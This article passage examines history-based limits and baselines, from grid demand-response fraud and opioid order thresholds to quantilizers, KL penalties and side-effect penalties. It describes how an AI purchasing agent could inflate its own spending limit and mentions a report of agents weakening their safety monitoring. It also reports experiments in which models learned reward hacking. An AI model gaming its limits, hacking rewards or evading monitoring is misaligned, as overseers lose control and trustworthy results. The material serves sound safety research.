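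Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from 14 August. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It ignores users' broadest permission rules. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance did not get worse over long sessions.

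Auto mode also changes the record for anyone who calculates limits from it. Sessions in which nobody approves individual actions would have become much more common within weeks of 14 August because Anthropic had changed a setting. With a 30-day rolling baseline, they would look normal by mid-September.

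## Raising the baseline on purpose

People have a reason to change their behaviour if they know it will set their next target or limit. The best-known example comes from planned economies. If a factory makes 1,100 tractors against a target of 1,000, its manager earns a bonus, but the planners may raise next year's target, so a prudent manager stops at 1,000. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes this use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

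A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the factory earns a bonus for each tractor above its target, and the planners compute the next target as a weighted average, with a weight of λ on this year's output:

next target = λ × output + (1 − λ) × current target

This is an exponentially weighted moving average. One extra tractor earns one bonus now, but it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ × (1 − λ), and so on. If the manager discounts future bonuses at a rate of r a year, the share of the bonus left after those later losses is:

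r / (r + λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the extra tractor is worth a sixth of its bonus. With λ = 0.1, it is worth half, so a target that adapts slowly distorts behaviour less.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial effects of this kind in experiments. The effects almost disappeared when there was competition in the labour market, whether the market favoured employers or workers.

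A spending limit reverses the incentive, because people usually want the limit to go up. Suppose the workshop's manager wants to raise the purchasing agent's limit from $200 a day to $800. The workshop needs $100 of supplies a day, and the limit is twice the 95th percentile of the last 30 daily totals. The manager has the agent buy two days' supplies at once on days 1 and 3, then four days' supplies on days 5 and 9. After 12 days the agent has spent $1,200, the same as usual, but the two highest totals in the window are now $400 each, so the limit is $800.

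No purchase exceeded the limit in force that day, and the workshop wasted nothing. A limit of twice the 30-day mean would have worked better here. It would have blocked the $400 purchases, and moving spending between days has little effect on the mean. To raise that limit to $800, the manager would have to make the agent spend an average of $400 a day.

### Spending before the year ends

A government department that leaves money unspent may get a smaller budget the next year, because it seems not to have needed the full amount. Officials then have a reason to spend everything, even on things of little value.

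US agencies spend heavily at the end of the financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that federal procurement spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. According to *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, that week accounts for 8.7 per cent of the year's spending and the last month for 16.5 per cent. If spending were spread evenly, the figures would be about 2 and 8 per cent.

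In an earlier version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) also found that information technology projects started at the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a quality rating below the central value.

This is good evidence that a deadline encourages waste, but weaker evidence that officials were protecting next year's budget. Liebman and Mahoney attribute the rush to the money expiring, which would cause a rush even if next year's budget were already settled. The 2013 version describes one agency that could carry unspent technology funds into the next year. Its technology spending did not surge at the end of the year, and the quality did not drop. If fear of a smaller budget had been the main cause, the agency would probably still have hurried to spend the money, though one agency is not enough to be sure.

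### Paying electricity users to consume less

Grid operators sometimes pay electricity users to cut their consumption when power is scarce, a practice known as demand response. An operator can measure how much a factory consumed, but not how much it would have consumed without the payment. It estimates that second figure, the baseline, from past consumption:

payment = price × (baseline − actual consumption)

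The baseline here sets a payment instead of a limit, but the user also gains from raising it. A factory can earn more by consuming less when the operator needs it to, or by consuming more while the operator is measuring the baseline.

In 2007 ISO New England, the grid operator, ran a programme that calculated each new participant's baseline from its first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, using a weighted average of the old baseline and that day's consumption. It left out any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to cut consumption, because a factory that often made real cuts would otherwise see its baseline fall and earn less for the same effort.

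But the exclusion also let a participant keep its first baseline indefinitely if the operator accepted an offer from it every day. Participants could easily arrange this because they were allowed to offer cuts for as little as $50 per megawatt-hour. That was almost always below the market price, so the operator nearly always accepted.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, investigated two paper mills in Maine that had their own generators. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the larger case, at the Rumford mill. The mill used about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it. During its five baseline days in July 2007, it cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, which cost an extra $120,000. It resumed normal generation after those five days.

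From 31 July until early February 2008, Rumford offered to cut its consumption on every working day. It never made a cut, but it appeared to because its ordinary consumption was far below the inflated baseline. New England's electricity customers paid more than $3.3 million for these reductions. Rumford received $2.8 million of that, nearly 24 times what it had spent on the extra power.

The Lincoln mill did the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). On each of its five baseline days, it turned a generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m., and bought 19 megawatts from the grid instead of 16 until 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000, and the mill later received $379,016.

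Lincoln's inflated baseline also depended heavily on the excluded days. The operator did not accept the mill's offers on seven days, five of them because the mill had missed the deadline. The few resulting updates lowered the baseline from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts by February, which removed more than half of the inflation.

Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return the $2.8 million. Because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, which in effect included $200,000 of the penalty. Lincoln denied intentionally creating a misleading baseline. FERC ordered it to pay a $5 million penalty and return the $379,016, but Lincoln went bankrupt too. It settled without admitting or denying fraud, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) notes that nobody yet knew how much it would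 actually pay. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) also reports penalties of $1.25 million for Richard Silkman, the consultant who had proposed the plan to Rumford, and $7.5 million for his firm.

In February 2008, ISO New England closed the gap by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, so that it would accept offers less often and baselines would update more regularly. It did not change how it calculated the baseline. Lincoln's last accepted offer was for 7 February, just before the increase.

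### Stadium lights in Baltimore

A baseline measured over a much shorter window can be raised in the same way. PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Maryland, let participants choose among several baselines. One of them compared consumption during an event with consumption in the hours around it on the same day. This reflected that day's weather, but participants knew about two hours ahead when an event would start, so they could raise the baseline by using more electricity beforehand.

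On 24 September 2010, just after PJM announced an event, witnesses saw the lights come on at Baltimore's Camden Yards baseball park, although the Orioles were not playing there that day. The stadium's owner took part in the programme through a company called Enerwise, the subject of another FERC order from 2013, also titled *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*. The owner's staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could before events. Before a test in August 2009, they switched on the lights, air handlers and other equipment, then shut them down 15 minutes before the test began.

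Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, return $20,726 in profits and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls, without admitting or denying a violation. The lights earned it nothing extra. The profits came from a separate problem, a promise to run together two backup generators that could not reliably run that way. For the three events in 2010, PJM noticed the unusual consumption and refused to use the same-day baseline. Measured by a different method, the stadium had still made the cuts it had promised.

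### When honest users lower their own baseline

A same-day baseline can also underpay the people who try hardest to save electricity. In the winter of 2022/23, Britain's grid operator, now called NESO, began paying households to use less electricity at certain times. It adjusted each household's baseline to reflect its use in the hours shortly before each of these periods, so a household that used less than normal in those hours got a lower baseline.

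NESO's *The Demand Flexibility Service Smart Meter Data Evaluation Winter 2022/23*, published in April 2025, examined about 139,000 households from three suppliers over 18 events. The adjustment lowered the baseline in 77 per cent of cases, counting each household once for each event it joined. The evaluation attributes this to households using less before the event, often from the start of the day. Some may have been out. Whatever the reason, the lower baseline made their measured reduction smaller, which reduced their reward.

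Suppose a household normally uses 1 kilowatt-hour in the event hour, turns its heating down at noon and uses 0.6 during the event. If the adjustment lowers its baseline to 0.7, the household gets credit for saving 0.1 kilowatt-hours instead of 0.4. The same rule would give extra credit to a neighbour who ran the tumble dryer just before the event.

NESO removed the adjustment from later versions of the scheme. The change protects households that start early, but a baseline taken only from earlier days fits less well when the weather changes.

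A baseline can also be set by measuring other people. According to FERC (2026), PJM used to apply a fixed estimate, based on historical data, to homes without detailed meters. It replaced that estimate with readings from a representative sample of current meters. PJM made the change for accuracy, but it should also make the baseline harder to inflate, because one household has little influence on the average of a large sample.

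### The US rule on unusual opioid orders

The worst failures of history-based limits involve prescription opioids, painkillers such as hydrocodone and oxycodone. US pharmacies buy them from wholesale distributors, and three companies (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) control about 85 per cent of the supply. A federal rule requires distributors to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that differ substantially from a normal pattern.

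The rule does not specify how to calculate what is normal. In 1998 the DEA described a system based on all customers' purchases from a distribution centre over 12 months and each customer's own monthly purchases. It flagged customers who exceeded the resulting figure in two consecutive months or in three out of six. But it produced its reports at the end of the month, after the pills had shipped.

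Many distributors later set monthly thresholds for each family of drugs. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff on opioid shipments to West Virginia, describes several of these systems. *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit on a distributor that lost its licence to sell controlled drugs, describes another.

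| Distributor | Monthly threshold |
|---|---|
| McKesson, 2007 | 8,000 doses of each of four drugs, for every customer |
| McKesson, 2013 | Based on the customer's purchases over 12 months |
| Cardinal Health, 2008 | Based on the customer's size and type of business, using all customers' past orders |
| H.D. Smith, 2008 | Three times the average for customers with similar total sales |
| Masters, after 2009 | The customer's highest monthly total in the past six months |

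Masters' rule had no multiplier, so it produced many false alarms. If nothing has changed, a new month has a one in seven chance of being higher than all of the last six. A pharmacy with steady business would trigger a review about every seven months for each drug it bought, and a growing one would trigger reviews much more often.

The rule's other weakness is that a pharmacy's own history can make very large orders look normal. H.D. Smith had no thresholds in 2007, when its monthly sales of hydrocodone to Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson, West Virginia, rose from 19,100 doses in July to 224,400 in November. About 3,200 people lived in Williamson. Once H.D. Smith compared the pharmacy with others of similar size, it never set the limit above 48,000 doses. Under Masters' rule, the limit in early 2008 would have been at least 224,400.

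### Five increases in two weeks

Hurley Drug Company, four blocks from Tug Valley Pharmacy, bought hydrocodone from Cardinal Health. In January 2008 Hurley reached its monthly threshold of 10,000 doses. Cardinal sent someone to visit the pharmacy on 3 June and concluded it was not a significant risk. Cardinal then raised the threshold five times.

| Date | New monthly threshold for hydrocodone |
|---|---|
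| 9 June 2008 | 27,000 doses |
| 13 June 2008 | 37,500 |
| 17 June 2008 | 45,000 |
| 19 June 2008 | 54,000 |
| 23 June 2008 | 155,000 |
| 8 March 2011 | 66,501 |

The committee found no explanation in Cardinal's files for any of the five increases. Cardinal told the committee that specialists had adjusted thresholds after reviewing all the circumstances. The final threshold stayed in place for almost three years, although Hurley's average monthly purchases from Cardinal fell from about 53,000 doses in 2009 to 11,000 in 2010. In 2010, Hurley's purchases could have risen 14-fold without prompting a review.

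A threshold that high also removes the prompt to review it. Cardinal's staff investigated customers when they reached their limits, and Hurley apparently never reached its limit after June 2008. That September, Cardinal learned that two pharmacies in Kentucky were refusing prescriptions from a doctor whose patients used Hurley. Cardinal investigated the doctor and found three earlier disciplinary actions, but left Hurley's threshold unchanged.

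Distributors also planned increases before customers needed them. In 2011, when Cardinal was about to become Hurley's main supplier, an employee wrote that knowing about such changes early helped to "better accommodate the growth factor". Staff at first expected to raise the thresholds, but after checking how much hydrocodone the pharmacy used, they cut the limit by more than half.

Raising a limit in advance is reasonable when a distributor knows that orders will grow for a good reason, and it spares patients a delay. But the growth will then not trigger an alert, so the distributor has to check the reason before raising the limit. Most of the distributors' written policies also let pharmacies request higher limits. The committee found cases in which distributors kept granting increases without properly investigating the reasons. Its report consists of case studies from the worst-affected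 part of the country, and the committee warns that they may not represent the companies' conduct elsewhere.

A pharmacy limited by one distributor could also buy more from others. While H.D. Smith was restricting Tug Valley Pharmacy, another distributor, Miami-Luken, increased its shipments to it by 350 per cent between 2008 and 2009. Until late 2012, Miami-Luken tracked controlled drugs only as a percentage of each pharmacy's total purchases, so a pharmacy could buy far more of them as long as it bought more of everything else.

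### Orders edited to fit

Masters introduced its system after paying $500,000 in 2009 to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. A computer program held any order that took a pharmacy above its limit. Staff were supposed to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and compare the order with a list of everything the pharmacy had recently dispensed. If doubts remained, they had to report the order to the DEA and refuse to ship it.

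In practice, staff often deleted held orders, or reduced them to fit the limit, and reported nothing. This may have kept some oxycodone off the market, but it also destroyed evidence by making the customer's orders look normal. A pharmacy's attempt to buy an unusual amount is a strong sign that something is wrong, even if the distributor ships less.

Staff who did ask for an explanation tended to accept it. One pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names or how many residents they had. In other cases, staff justified an order by saying it was within the customer's limit, although the program had held it for exceeding that limit.

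An administrative judge thought Masters had largely complied, because it needed to report an order only if staff found that the drugs were likely to reach the illegal market. The head of the DEA disagreed and revoked the company's registration. In 2017 the appeals court upheld the decision, ruling that a held order was suspicious unless an investigation removed the suspicion.

The court also accepted that an order can be suspicious without being unusual for the pharmacy that placed it. Some of the pharmacies Masters supplied made 60 per cent or more of their sales in controlled drugs, and at one, buyers paid cash for 85 per cent of their controlled prescriptions. Comparing a pharmacy with its own past would miss both signs if they had been there from the start.

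### McKesson's two settlements

McKesson's 2007 programme required staff to investigate customers who exceeded 8,000 doses, but its written policy did not tell them to block the orders. The committee found that one pharmacy, Sav-Rite, bought more on an average day than its threshold for the whole month, and McKesson kept supplying it.

In 2008 McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle allegations that it had not reported suspicious orders. It then turned its thresholds into hard limits, so a pharmacy whose order exceeded the threshold could buy nothing more from that drug family until the next month. But in 2017 McKesson acknowledged that it had still failed to identify or report some orders that it should have recognised as suspicious. It settled that year for $150 million, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Combating the Opioid Epidemic* (2018).

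The 2017 agreement also barred McKesson's sales department, which had an interest in higher limits, from having the final say on any threshold. The pharmacies' motives are harder to infer from these records. A pharmacy that supplies the illegal market wants the pills, so its purchases would raise a history-based limit whether or not it intended to. The clearest evidence of deliberate action concerns the distributors, which raised thresholds by hand or changed orders to fit them.

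### Limits that get in the way of treatment

Those penalties were for missing or failing to report suspicious orders. A distributor that wrongly refuses an order may lose a sale but is much less likely to lose its licence, so it has good reason to set thresholds low. The DEA warned in 2015 that arbitrary thresholds harm legitimate patients and are no substitute for investigating customers.

The problem affects buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat addiction to other opioids because it reduces cravings and withdrawal symptoms. Buprenorphine is a controlled drug, so the rule on suspicious orders applies to it. The US has tried to get it to more patients, and in December 2022 Congress abolished the special authorisation that doctors had needed to prescribe it. As more patients are treated, pharmacies place larger orders, which thresholds based on past orders treat as a warning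 sign. Pharmacists have reported that distributors' limits left them short of buprenorphine or unwilling to take on new patients.

Suppose a pharmacy has 20 buprenorphine patients, each of whom takes 60 tablets a month. Under a rule like Masters', its limit is 1,200 tablets, so a 21st patient would put its order over the limit. If the distributor cuts the order back to 1,200 and calculates the next limit from what it shipped, the limit will never rise.

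A limit based on similar pharmacies would have worked well for Tug Valley, but it can be even stricter here. If most pharmacies of that size stock little buprenorphine and sell an average of 200 tablets a month, a limit of three times the average is 600 tablets, enough for ten patients. Patients turned away elsewhere go to the few pharmacies that stock it, which raises those pharmacies' sales even further above the average. A high share of controlled drugs, one of the warning signs in the Masters case, would also count against a pharmacy that specialises in treating addiction.

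It is hard to say how many patients have gone without treatment for this reason. A distributor's records show the orders it refused, but not the patients a pharmacist turned away to avoid placing a larger order.

### Could an AI agent do this?

The purchasing agent could raise its own limit the same way the workshop's manager could. If it is instructed to keep the workshop supplied and can see how the company calculates its limit, buying several days' supplies at once would raise the limit and help it complete a large order later. The researchers Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov have derived mathematical bounds on how fast an attacker who controls only part of the incoming data can shift a detector that updates itself from those data.

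There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent inflating its own baseline, although ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers OpenAI's account of agents that weakened its safety monitoring. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents do not inflate their baselines, because an agent that buys four days' supplies at once leaves the same spending record whether the purpose was a higher limit or fewer deliveries. FERC could establish the paper mills' intent because it had their emails and their managers' sworn testimony.

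## Training an agent to stay close to past behaviour

The limits described so far all check an agent's actions from outside. They do not change which actions the agent attempts, so an agent that pursues its task harder reaches the limit more often. A designer can instead build the comparison with past behaviour into how the agent chooses actions, so that it looks for useful actions mainly among those a trusted person might have taken.

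### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, which she presented in 2016. The agent starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under trusted behaviour. It then:

1. ranks the actions by how useful they appear
2. keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability under the base distribution
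3. picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability

Suppose the workshop's manager placed orders by hand for years, and the purchasing agent has a model of those orders. With q = 0.01, the agent considers the orders the manager might place this week, keeps the 1 per cent that score highest and picks one of them. An agent that always took the highest-scoring order would choose a fraudulent supplier with impossibly low prices every time. The quantilizer chooses that supplier at most 100 times as often as the manager would have.

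The factor of 100 comes from the third step. The actions that remain have a total probability of q, so the agent divides each by q to make them add up to 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm action a does, which is zero or more. Then:

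expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (sum of D(a) × h(a)) / q

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted behaviour, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If one in a million of the manager's orders is harmful, the agent's rate of harmful orders with q = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000. The agent reaches that rate only if every harmful order ranks in the top 1 per cent. If harm were unrelated to the ranking, the rate would stay at one in a million.

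After a regime change the factor is still 100, but the base rate may have changed. Suppose criminals take over several suppliers' email accounts, and one in 1,000 of the orders the manager would normally place now sends money to thieves. The bound rises to one in 10, but a designer relying on the old record still believes it is one in 10,000. No choice of q can bring the bound back to one in 10,000, because even an exact copy of the manager (q = 1) would send money to thieves once in 1,000 orders.

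The derivation also requires that hidden effects are never good. If large hidden benefits from some of the manager's orders cancelled out large hidden harms from others, the average would look safe, and the agent might select the harmful orders without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but scored points for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the score fell over. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee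 applied.

### Many choices in a row

The bound covers a single choice. If the agent makes 1,000 choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful choice is nearly 10 per cent.

Harm that takes several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if the buyer changes the delivery address, agrees to pay in advance and then places a large order. If the manager does each of these independently on one occasion in 100, all three happen one time in a million. But if each step ranks in the top 1 per cent when it comes up, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time, and the fraud becomes certain. A quantilizer can multiply expected harm by up to 1/q in a single choice, and by up to (1/q)^n over n choices.

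To keep the overall factor at 100 over 30 choices, the designer would have to set q to about 0.86 for each choice. The agent could then avoid only the worst-looking 14 per cent of the manager's options, which leaves little room to improve on the manager. Applying the method once to a complete plan for the month would also keep the factor at 100, but the agent would need to judge complete plans in advance.

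For single choices, a simple approximation is for the agent to draw 100 actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability of being chosen is at most 100 times its base probability, and the same bound on harm holds. Training a model to behave this way by itself is harder, and a 2026 discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

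### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a softer version of the idea. After a model has learned to imitate text, they often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rewards them, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Scoring systems make mistakes, and a model may learn to exploit them instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. To discourage this, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. (A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity to maximise as:

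average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The distance a model has moved from the reference is measured in nats. If the reference gives a certain response one time in 100 and the trained model always gives it, the trained model has moved by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. In practice, developers estimate the penalty token by token and add the reward at the end of the response.

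In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert derives the policy that maximises this quantity. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000. A response that the reference rarely gives can therefore become common, although one it never gives keeps a probability of zero.

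A KL limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never moves more than 4.6 nats from its base distribution, but other policies within 4.6 nats can do far more harm. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a very large ratio adds little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so large ratios add much more. The table shows the highest rate of harm each limit permits when set just loose enough to allow every quantilizer with q = 0.01.

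| Limit | Base rate of one in a million | Base rate of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% | 32% |
| KL of at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 75% |

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in language-model training. The chi-squared penalty often gave better results than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of β. They also proved that if the reward correlates with the designer's true goal under the base policy, staying close to that policy can guarantee an improvement on the true goal.

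The proof measures closeness by both the agent's actions and the situations it gets into, which matters for long tasks because small differences in action can add up. A purchasing agent that orders one extra box a day acts almost exactly like the manager, but after a year the storeroom is full.

Developers sometimes update the reference during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that periodically replaces it with the current model, making it a kind of rolling baseline. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(reward/β), so the ideal result after i rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. After ten rounds, the penalty is in effect a tenth as strong, even though β is unchanged. The drift did no harm in their tests, and on a summarisation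 task the method beat a fixed reference in three of four comparisons. They attribute this to the method's effect on the training process.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty to a reference policy. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out, in GLM-5's case to speed up improvement. Both recipes instead limit how far the model may drift from the slightly older version that generated the latest training responses.

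### What an imitator cannot rule out

The reference policy is usually an imitation of trusted behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) treats the gap between the imitation and the real behaviour as the central problem. Suppose the manager would never pay an unknown supplier in advance, but the imitator has seen too few cases to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still a good copy by the usual measures. An agent can pay unknown suppliers in advance every time with a KL divergence of only about 6.9 nats from the imitator, although its divergence from the real manager is infinite.

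The argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions the trusted person would never take, because it does not know enough to exclude them.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. A strategy for getting nearly the highest possible reward has a short description, such as "search for whatever scores best".
4. A careful imitator prefers simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

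Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates the manager, a slightly longer one acts the same until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. No record from before the event can distinguish the two, so the longer program loses weight only for its length. If it needs 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, and an agent that switches to it adds at most about 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. This limit applies to the total, however long the agent continues.

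More training data helps very little, because as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Unprecedented events are likely to be frequent after a regime change, so the constraint may be weakest when the workshop most needs it.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

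With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but the reference model then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 per cent with the 10-nat ones.

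A budget of 10 nats would allow an agent to do in every conversation what the reference does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the average KL per token fell, but silences became no less frequent. They therefore recommend monitoring the total KL rather than the average per token.

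The experiment supports the first two steps of the argument and part of the fourth. It does not test the third, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Mixtral is also very different from the idealised imitator, and a silent teacher is a mild failure.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, based on an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the manager reordering from the usual supplier and 0.1 to switching, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator reorders with probability 0.6, switches with probability 0.1, and asks the manager with the remaining probability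 of 0.3.

If the models the imitator keeps include the true model of the manager, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the manager would. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the manager, and giving any probability to an action the manager would never take makes the KL divergence infinite. The agent therefore has to avoid actions the manager might never take, not just those the manager is known never to take.

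Someone must be available to answer the agent's requests for help, though in theory these become rare as the agent learns. A regime change would probably make the models' predictions differ and bring the requests back, which would be useful to the workshop if the manager has time to answer them. But if the models all predict that the manager would reorder from the usual supplier, the agent does not ask, even if thieves now control that supplier's email account.

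Nobody can yet run this imitator because its calculations are intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might leave out an important possibility.

### Does closeness limit reward hacking?

Ackermann and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that a KL penalty can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how answers are checked. They trained a small language model on school mathematics, with another small model judging its answers. Accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without the penalty but rose to 55.5 per cent with it. In similar runs without the penalty, an even smaller model produced answers full of brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rated as good. When a simple program checked the answers instead, the penalty did not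 help, and it reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent.

The best result with the judge, 67.8 per cent, came from a method that favours solutions whose reward changes little when the model changes slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to depend on small details. This method does not compare the model with its past.

Other tests found little protection. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with loopholes. They told the models about the loopholes and asked them not to use them. They trained with no penalty, with β = 0.005 and with β = 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat at most of these settings. By the formula above, one point of reward at β = 0.02 multiplies the odds of a response by e^50, so even the larger penalty could exclude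 very little. In a follow-up, UK AISI, the government institute where they work, found that models trained with a KL penalty still cheated but that their written reasoning reflected the cheating less.

A penalty may leave the proportion of accepted answers that are cheats unchanged, because under the formula training multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. Suppose a model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, fails 30 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of the time gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. One in seven accepted answers is then a cheat. Training can reduce the failures, but that proportion will stay the same whatever the value of β.

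Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from this result and show that real training departs from it. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker. At first, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced the share to 2.5 per cent. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent, not clearly different from the start, and with a larger training step it rose by 60 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer accepted on all of them is reinforced by training on each one.

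If a model inherits much of its cheating from the reference policy, cleaning up that policy should help. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that removing examples of cheating from the data used to prepare the starting model kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and did not stop the model from improving at the real task. This method works only for exploits that someone can recognise in the data beforehand.

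### Baselines for side effects

An agent can also do damage that its reward does not mention, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study penalties that compare the state of the world with a baseline state:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state)

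One of their measures of distance is how much harder other states are to reach, on average, than they would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase scores highly because no later action can restore it. They compared three baselines.

The starting state works like a fixed baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for every later change, including changes it did not cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly from its starting state, so the agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt. A purchasing agent with the same penalty might lock the storeroom to avoid losing reward when staff use up supplies.

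The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

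The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. The agent is penalised once for each change, which then becomes part of the baseline. This removed both problems in the simulations, but it has a weakness similar to the upward drift of a rolling spending limit.

Suppose the workshop keeps 100 irreplaceable spare parts. The agent earns five points for using one, and each missing part counts as a distance of 1, with β = 1. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gains a net four points for each part it uses, so it can use one a day until none are left. Using the parts gradually doesn't lower the total penalty compared with using them all at once, but the penalty for each part stays the same however many are already gone. Under the starting-state baseline, a part used on the first day incurs a one-point penalty on each of the 100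 days, which adds up to far more than the five points earned for using it.

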